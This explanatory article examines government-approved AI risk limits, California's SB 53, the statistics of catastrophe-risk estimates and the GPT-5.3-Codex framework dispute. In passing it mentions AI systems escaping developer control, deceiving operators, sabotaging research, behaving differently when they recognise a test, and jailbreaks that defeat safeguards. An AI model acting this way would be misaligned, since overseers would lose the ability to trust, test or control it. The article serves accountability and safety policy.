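# Government-approved AI risk limits and the accountability of developers

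## What an approved AI risk limit is, and why its effect is disputed

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves how much risk their products may impose on others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers the company tests for, when it adds safeguards and who decides. Some researchers and legislators want governments to take over part of that decision by publicly stating the maximum risk a developer may impose. An approved limit is a level of risk that a public authority has adopted or endorsed in this way.

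Other hazardous industries have worked like this for decades. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. It found that in all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must then show that their products meet it. AI relies mainly on self-governance and voluntary commitments.

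People disagree about whether an approved limit would make AI developers more accountable. Supporters expect a public number to give regulators, courts, employees and voters something definite to point to when a company takes too much risk. Critics expect what they call risk laundering, in which the company takes as much risk as before but now has official approval for it.

### The parts of a limit

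Safety standards define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies this definition to frontier AI. A limit therefore needs a harm and a probability, along with several other details before anyone can check it. For example, a limit might allow a developer to impose at most a 1 in 10,000 chance, in any year, of an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

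The limit covers only single events that kill many people. It excludes economic ruin, as well as 1,000 deaths spread over 1,000 separate incidents. It also sets no upper bound on the death toll, so the same annual probability of 1 in 10,000 applies to an event that kills 1,000 people and one that kills a billion. The expected number of deaths per year is 0.1 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that regulators who set limits on deaths more commonly use several pairs of numbers, so that a larger toll can have a lower permitted probability.

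A limit's strictness also depends on which routes to disaster share it. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. US launch rules once set a separate threshold of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, regulators replaced these with a single threshold of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total risk allowed hardly changed, since three times 30 in a million is about 1 in 10,000, but anyone comparing the two figures without knowing their scope would think the rule had become three times looser. The AI limit above covers all routes to disaster together, including engineered pandemics, attacks on power grids and systems that escape their operators' control.

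Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year window could miss deaths that result from a model's use that year but occur later.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the limit applies to each developer, each model or the whole industry. If six developers each sit exactly at a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and their risks are independent, the public faces a combined risk of about 1 in 1,700 a year, or roughly 1 in 170 over a decade. If the same limit applied to the whole industry, somebody would have to divide it among the six, and an equal share would be 1 in 60,000. If it applied to each model, a company could raise its allowance by releasing more models.

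An AI risk limit also has to define the area it covers and which harms count as caused by the model. The US nuclear thresholds cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, but no such radius makes sense for a service sold worldwide. For causation, Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They add that this test alone would include a tremendous number of marginal contributions. One option they offer is to count direct effects, including what malicious users do with the model, and exclude effects such as harm to workers whom AI displaces.

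Careless wording would weaken a limit most in its definition of the baseline, the situation against which added risk is measured. Terrorists and hackers existed before AI, so for those dangers Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose three companies release models that give a would-be poisoner equally good help. Each model accounts for the whole increase if the baseline is a world without AI, but adds almost nothing if the baseline is a world in which the other two have already been released. All three would pass under the second baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to.

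A limit that specified all these points might allow a developer's models to add no more than 0.01 percentage points a year to the probability of a single event, anywhere in the world, that kills 1,000 or more people and would not have happened without those models. Even this limit would not specify who estimates the probability.

### How strict is 1 in 10,000?

The example figure is lax by the standards of other industries. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's safety framework by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on the literature about events that kill 1,000 or more people, which was also Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The maximum yearly chance of such an event that other industries tolerate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The example matches the loosest of these maximums and is a million times looser than the strictest. The level considered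 "broadly acceptable" is generally a hundred times lower than the maximum.

Koessler and colleagues report two national examples that show how widely risk limits vary. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK's Health and Safety Commission treated a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office set its "unacceptable" limit at 1 in a billion. A company operating just under the British limit of 1 in 10,000 would deserve little credit, because that limit marks the point where an activity becomes intolerable.

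The figure of 1 in 10,000 also appears in US nuclear safety, where Behrens and Özcan give it as the ceiling for reactor failure, per reactor-year. But a reactor core can be damaged without killing anyone. They give 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity.

These comparisons should carry less weight than the neat powers of ten suggest. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few, with the exception of shipping, had systematically analyzed costs and benefits. The range shows what officials have been willing to approve, but it doesn't establish the right limit for AI, whose benefits and worst case may both be larger than shipping's.

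Many industries also use two risk limits where the example has one. Above the upper limit, no benefit justifies the risk. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A company can easily treat a single limit as a target, but under ALARP it remains accountable for reducing risk further after it gets below the upper limit.

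### SB 53 and the rules that resemble a limit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. It contains no probability limit, but people can mistake several of its provisions for one.

The statute relies on a harm definition, which states how large a harm must be to count. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped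 the control of its developer or user. A risk limit would give a probability where this definition has only "foreseeable and material", so it is unclear whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material.

SB 53 also allows for capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Ability is easier to test than risk, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. A developer can use a risk limit to set a capability threshold. It would start with the tolerable probability of disaster, work out how a model's abilities could lead to that disaster, and put the threshold at the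 level of ability where the probability would cross the limit. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to mass harm and gave little attention to how likely that was.

Legislators have also used computing power as a trigger for oversight. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a former US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10^26. SB 53 also uses 10^26 to determine which models it covers. These thresholds identify models for scrutiny but do not set an acceptable level of risk.

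SB 53 mostly requires developers to follow a process. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires the framework to describe, among other things, how the company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each new frontier model must have a transparency report. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is unlawful, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

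Only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, these can reach $1 million per violation, and a developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation.

So the company writes the rule and the attorney general enforces it. A developer that published a framework tolerating a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, and then followed it, would not violate either of those sections by taking the risk, though it would face embarrassment, perhaps severe. Under an approved limit, the company would no longer set that number.

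### What counts as approval

Approval can take several legal forms, and they differ in how much force the number has.

A legislature can write the limit into a statute, which makes it most clearly the work of elected representatives but slow to change. Or it can empower an agency to set the limit by rule, which is easier to revise and lets specialists do the calculations. Agencies can consult the public when they set a limit, and Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 safety goals as an example. An official limit may also bind nobody directly. The commission uses its safety goals to judge whether power plants in general need new requirements, and the goals affect plant operators through those requirements.

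An authority can also approve a figure that the company has proposed. British nuclear regulation is similar. Behrens and Özcan describe how each operator submits a safety case, a structured argument that its facility is safe enough, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges individually. For AI, an agency would review and accept a developer's safety framework, including whatever level of risk the developer thinks tolerable. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and follow it, but not to get official approval.

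Guidance is the weakest form. The US standards agency NIST recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework that companies define "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found little in the framework on how to do so. If NIST set a figure, companies would not have to follow it, but a company that stayed below it could still cite it.

As of December 2026, none of the laws and official documents discussed here contains an enacted probability limit for frontier AI, though a country-by-country search could turn up an exception. The EU AI Act calls for risk measures that take account of severity and probability, but it gives no number. The frontier AI bills before the US Congress have not been enacted. Britain has no frontier AI statute, and its science and technology department does not set dangerous-capability thresholds, a cruder kind of limit, in areas that belong to other departments,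 according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Companies have not set clear risk limits on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they state a risk tolerance, ideally as a percentage chance of a given number of deaths or amount of damage. One framework received a zero even though it already assigned scores to risks and its developer only had to name the score at which it would stop. The graders also found no sign that this developer had consulted the public or a regulator about how much risk to accept.

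### The case for a public number

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They argue first that risk thresholds address harm to society directly, and so may align a company's conduct with society's concerns, whereas a capability threshold can target an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also argue that a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to call the risk acceptable once it sees the estimate. A threshold set in advance removes that freedom and ties the estimate to a decision. They concede that this gives the company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they want thresholds to inform decisions for now, not determine them, which is a much more cautious position than demanding a pass-or-fail limit.

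The British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want the government, which answers to Parliament, to have the final say on what risks society should accept. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also objects that the UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with the companies. If the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act. The committee lists weak liability rules and poor protection for whistleblowers as separate gaps, so it evidently does not expect a threshold alone to make developers accountable.

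*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that industry cannot be left to set tolerances alone. It cites a survey in which 51 to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties, which need not mean governments, should set them. For a larger survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and authorities can enforce, and most thought a company should disclose a breach publicly. This survey is good evidence that experts distrust company-set thresholds but weaker evidence that they want thresholds at all. Schuett, Choi and colleagues did not ask that directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have made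 thresholds seem desirable.

Supporters base the accountability thesis on these points. At present, deciding whether a developer was reckless requires deciding what recklessness means, and the developer knows most of the facts. They argue that with an approved limit, someone other than the developer settles the meaning beforehand, and the only remaining question is whether the risk exceeded the limit.

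### The laundering objection

Critics respond by first questioning where the number would come from. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), elected representatives, regulators and experts set older American safety thresholds through broad deliberation, whereas AI technologists are trying to set risk tolerances themselves. A government short of expertise may adopt the industry's figure, which then looks like a scientific finding even though it is a choice about whose lives to risk, and for what. Participants at a workshop of the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute made a similar point; the write-up, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns that a numerical threshold can conceal how far it depends on value judgements. Compliance may then become mere paperwork, a danger that individual experts raised in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks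 from General-Purpose AI* (2024). If people die, the company can say, perhaps as a legal defence, that it stayed within the risk the state allowed, and the officials who approved the limit have their own reasons to agree.

Supporters and critics of government-approved limits partly agree. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* accepts public risk thresholds in principle. It treats those for nuclear systems as a model and objects that AI companies are writing their own. Supporters mostly share that objection. The two sides disagree about whether a government that approves an AI limit would really choose and enforce it, or would sign off on what a developer had already decided to do.

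Suppose a developer estimates its own risk at 1 in 20,000 a year and releases a model, and an attacker uses the model to kill 2,000 people. Under SB 53, the attorney general would ask whether the company had followed its framework. If a limit of 1 in 10,000 were in force, a supporter would expect investigators to examine the estimate, find out who checked it and show that it was too low. A critic would expect the company's lawyers to use the estimate as a defense before then, arguing that it was half the permitted risk, that unlikely things happen, and that the state had accepted those odds. A single disaster cannot prove that the estimate was wrong, so the event alone would not show which prediction is right. But the critic's prediction would look much weaker if an internal estimate before the release had been 1 in 1,000, because the company would have known before the attack that its risk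 was ten times the public limit.

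## How a developer's risk is estimated and compared with the limit

To produce estimates like the 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 in that example, a developer has to break a possible disaster into steps, estimate each one and combine the results. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but a developer has no such records because the AI catastrophes that a limit addresses haven't happened. Nuclear engineers have used this step-by-step method since a US reactor study of 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts.

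### From evidence to a probability

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating risk from AI. Analysts choose scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small company, and split each into parts small enough to estimate. They estimate the risk without AI, pick test results that indicate how much AI would help, and ask experts to use those results to estimate a range for each part. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and combines them to give a range for the total risk.

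The risk from deliberate misuse depends mainly on the number of attempts, the help the model gives, the failure rate of its safeguards and the size of the harm. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a weapon. Unrestricted help from the model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 500, the safeguards fail to stop 1 group in 25, and 1 successful attack in 10 kills at least 1,000 people. Multiplying these invented figures gives an added risk of such an attack of 1 in 12,500 a year, just below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards instead fail to stop 1 group in 10, the added risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

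*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates, step by step, the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people builds a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would get past practical obstacles such as the screening of DNA orders, and what share would try in a given year. He then estimated the chance that the virus would spread and the number of deaths if it did. He concluded that about 89,000 people could already make such a virus but hardly any want to, which puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.15% a year.

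Righetti then supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, this raised the number of capable people to 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave a somewhat lower median estimate of 0.6%. They had read his reasoning first, so their broad agreement is a check on the model rather than independent evidence for it.

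A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a developer to add 0.01 percentage points of risk a year. Righetti estimates an increase of about 0.85 points, or 85 times as much, from a single scenario. His figure is for AI with no new safeguards and isn't divided among developers. But a developer whose model alone caused that increase would need safeguards that removed about 99% of it to stay within the limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards),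 and if the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. That is still 0.1 percentage points above the original estimate, a difference ten times the limit, although subtracting one median from another is crude at this scale. Developers also don't control DNA screening, so a law about another industry could change their risk estimates.

Multiplying probabilities can give a misleading estimate when the events depend on each other. Suppose a model's training to refuse and a separate filter each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If their failures are unrelated, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, 1 in 100 does. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

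They also warn that analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a developer is over the approved limit, but not that it is under it.

### How far the experts disagree

Few researchers have published models of how AI's hacking abilities could cause harm, as GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* points out. One of the most detailed is in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025). They modeled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step. They measured AI's ability by its scores on two tests, Cybench, which contains 40 hacking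 challenges, and BountyBench, which is built from 40 real software flaws.

The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how AI that can solve a given test task would change ransomware attacks on small companies, including the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage. They estimated everything twice, with a discussion in between, which is known as a Delphi study. This one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert.

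The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different specialists. Both the humans and the AI estimated the ransomware scenario, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the AI's. Jackson and colleagues consider this use of AI circular, because the system making the estimates is the same kind as the one being assessed.

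The results suggested that AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They didn't model how defenders would respond, and they assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates don't account for a developer's safeguards. They also estimated expected yearly losses in dollars, whereas checking a developer against a limit on events that kill 1,000 people requires the probability that harm exceeds a set size. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer such a probability, and that estimating it well would probably require modeling extreme cases separately.

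One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this line of work, guessed that asking experts directly for the final probability would work better than building a model. Someone from the project conceded in reply that relying on two tests was probably the project's main limitation.

Forecasters and experts also disagree widely when asked directly for an estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and biology experts how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least a 200-fold difference. These estimates cover all human causes, including laboratory accidents, so agreeing on the risk that AI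 adds would be even harder.

The same people also predicted the result of a randomized trial, so their accuracy can be checked, which is rarely possible. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to building a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Superforecasters were the most accurate forecasters and virologists were the least accurate.

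Experts have also underestimated what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Because forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical help to novices, a regulator can't correct their estimates by lowering them all by a standard amount.

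### Median, mean or upper bound

An honest estimate is a range, so the law has to say which point in the range must be below the limit. Suppose a developer's estimate has a median of 1 in 100,000 a year and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. The true risk is then as likely to be above 1 in 100,000 as below it, and there is a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning it forms a bell curve when plotted on a scale of powers of ten.

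The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The 95th percentile here is 100 times the median, and it lies 1.645σ above the median on the log scale, so σ is ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.8. Since exp(2.8²/2) is about 50, the mean is about 50 times the median of 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,000.

| Statistic | Developer's figure, per year | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Median needed to pass, with the same spread |
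|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes, ten times below | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mean | About 1 in 2,000 | Fails, five times above | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails, ten times above | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The mean is the best candidate for "the probability" of a disaster, because it is the number that someone with these beliefs should use to bet on whether one will happen next year. The median doesn't depend on how high the upper estimates are, so it would stay at 1 in 100,000 even if the 95th percentile were 1 in 10.

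The mean depends mostly on the part of the estimate with the least evidence behind it. In this example, nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from the 5% of cases in which the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. The developer could therefore get under the limit by claiming more certainty, without making the model any safer. If it kept the same median but claimed a 95th percentile of 1 in 10,000, its mean would be about 1 in 38,000 and it would pass.

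Real estimates can be this lopsided. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues gave to human experts, the mean was above the middle half of the distribution.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Greater uncertainty raises the upper bound, which gives a developer a reason to gather evidence. Using an upper bound could also block a fairly safe model because nobody has studied it enough. Lawmakers need to specify which statistic the limit applies to, since a limit stated only as "1 in 10,000" leaves the developer free to report its median estimate.

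### Why a clean record proves little

A developer whose true rate is exactly at the limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, has a probability of 0.9999⁵, or 0.9995, of going five years without an event. At a hundred times the limit, 1 in 100 a year, the probability is still 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Five years without an event therefore favor the lower rate by only 1.05 to 1, and favoring it by 20 to 1 would take about 300 years. By then the developer would have replaced its models many times, so the record wouldn't describe the current one.

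A regulator would learn much more from an event, but only after at least 1,000 people had died. The probability of at least one event in five years is about 0.0005 at the lower rate and 0.049 at the higher one, so an event in that time would favor the higher rate by about 98 to 1. Even that might not settle the argument, because someone who had thought the lower rate a thousand times more plausible beforehand would still favor it by about 10 to 1.

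Analysts therefore need evidence that arrives sooner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Bayesian methods, which start with an expert's estimate and revise it when new information comes in, such as test results for a new model. Trials can also check single steps in the chain, though no trial can show how many people want to start an epidemic. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters how poorly the novices had done, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of answers narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so conformity may explain some of the narrowing.

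### Who controls the estimate

At present, developers largely assess themselves. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), for example, the company that makes the Grok models estimates the probability and severity of each risk, applies its own acceptance criteria and decides whether to release the model. Developers don't always have to produce a number, so some estimates can't be compared with a limit such as 1 in 10,000. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the accepted formats for a risk estimate include a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", and a grid that combines a likelihood such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high".

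The developer has the best evidence about the risk, including tests of unreleased models and logs of attempted misuse. It also loses money if the estimate comes out too high. It could pass without lying, by leaving out an awkward scenario or treating two related safeguards as independent, and each choice might look defensible by itself. In the hypothetical weapon example, changing one safeguard figure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 25 turned a failure into a pass.

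Some workshop participants wanted developers to build at least the basic risk model, and outside evaluators to be able to challenge it with their own information. Jackson and colleagues add that no organization should sell services to a developer and later audit it. Outsiders need to see the details of a risk model to challenge them, but a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Participants therefore favored sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. The public would then have to trust those bodies on the most important assumptions.

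An official estimator might not be neutral either. Workshop participants discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for combining separate estimates, but noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low figures.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

When informed people differ by a factor of 200, a figure such as 1 in 12,500 is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Adding detail to the model may make this worse. Workshop participants worried that a very detailed model built on sparse data gives a false sense of accuracy, while its results vary widely with poorly grounded assumptions. A limit on risk requires an estimate of the total, but Jackson and colleagues think comparisons can be more reliable than totals, since two models may give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard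 as most helpful.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that developers already make these judgments without writing them down. xAI, for example, weighs "the scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether to accept a risk, which requires having some probability in mind, however vague. If the number is written down, other people can find the assumption they reject and see whether the estimate turns out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues argue in their paper on method that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, reviewers know that something needs fixing, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

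This is a good argument for making developers write their estimates down, but a weaker one for a pass-or-fail limit. A company's decision to release a model rarely depends on whether the risk is 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 12,000, but its compliance would if the limit were between those figures. With current methods, a regulator could reasonably act on an estimate a hundred times over the limit, but could conclude very little from one that was 20% over.

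### Limits on test results

A government could avoid some of these problems by limiting something it can measure. xAI set itself limits of this kind in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which is quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

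Anyone with the questions and access to the model can quickly check figures like these, and there is little room for argument about medians and means. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error would usually change a 5% result by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Such results give a much less clear indication of the risk of catastrophe. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, and if each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK, the test used for the honesty limit, "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

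A developer may also fail to comply with a limit that is easy to check. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it said the MASK results weren't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The critique pointed out that the limit contained no such exception, and that xAI hadn't said whether the model met the limit on restricted queries. This is modest evidence in favor of public limits, because an outsider found the discrepancy by comparing two company documents. That would have been impossible if xAI had only promised to keep risk "acceptable".

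But the limit was xAI's own, and the company could change it. In its 2026 framework, xAI's explanation of how it accepts risks mentions thresholds and safety margins but gives no figures for them. xAI still publishes some measurements. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports how often the model answered harmful queries from the company's own collection, and reports that it refused almost all of them in chat.

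Even if a government set the test limit, regulators would still need a chain of estimates to justify it. Someone would have to estimate how a model answering 1 in 20 restricted queries would affect the chance of 1,000 deaths, and repeat the estimate as models and attackers changed.

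## How a fixed limit helps a regulator prove a violation

The law sets a numerical limit, someone measures the thing it limits, a recorded result above the limit counts as a violation, and a penalty follows. In a speeding case, the prosecutor has to prove that a car was doing 95 in a 70 zone, but not that 95 was dangerous.

Suppose a developer estimates a model's risk at 1 in 1,000 a year and releases it. Without an approved limit, a regulator would have to persuade a court that the risk was too high. The developer could reply that the model speeds up medical research, or that competitors accept similar odds. If the law set the limit at 1 in 10,000, the regulator could prove a violation with only the estimate and the release date. The developer's arguments might reduce the penalty, but they wouldn't be a defense.

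A fixed limit defines how much risk is too much, but the regulator must still show how large the risk was. In a civil case, it normally has to prove that its claim is more likely true than not, which is a problem if the law prohibits a *true* risk above 1 in 10,000. The uncertain estimate from the previous section has a median of 1 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000, so there is only about a 1 in 5 chance that the true risk is above the limit. The regulator would lose even though the mean estimate is five times the limit, because the burden of proof would in effect apply the limit to the median.

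A law could avoid this by limiting the estimate itself. The developer would have to estimate the risk by a prescribed method before release, and couldn't release the model if the mean estimate was above 1 in 10,000. The regulator would then compare the estimate with the limit, and any dispute would be about whether the developer had followed the method. The law would also need to make it a violation not to produce an estimate, or a developer could avoid exceeding the limit by never measuring.

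### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early dispute over California's SB 53 involved a capability threshold that didn't include a probability, and a rule that OpenAI had written for itself. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long computing tasks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated it "High" in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model with that rating. It had passed the company's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests, and in one of them it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

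Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's new AI safety law. The group argued that a High rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a missing safeguard could be a violation.

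The disputed text is one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists what a High cybersecurity rating requires, including High-standard safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use inside OpenAI. That column doesn't mention autonomy. The next column describes the risks that AI could automate and multiply existing cyberattacks and that a model could get around OpenAI's own controls. The table describes only the second risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

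The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written, so the High rating was enough to trigger the requirement. OpenAI read the two columns together. It said the misalignment safeguards address the second risk, which arises only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and promised to state the intended meaning explicitly in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

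The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards column states other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added autonomy as another. Elsewhere the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability as one claim a company might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That suggests autonomy is part of the safety assessment rather than a reason to skip it. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the column's heading ties each safeguard to a specific risk.

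Even on the stricter reading, a prosecutor would also have to prove that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, because releasing it to the public wouldn't by itself break the requirement. The system card confirms that staff used the model, but it doesn't say how widely. OpenAI also concedes in the card that its monitoring of this use, which happened after the fact, wouldn't be adequate for the kind of safeguards report in question.

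If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute depends on how autonomous the model was, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyber operations. But the US government's AI testing center saw it keep making progress on hard cyber tasks for tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that its hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI had treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards, but it treated the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to add them.

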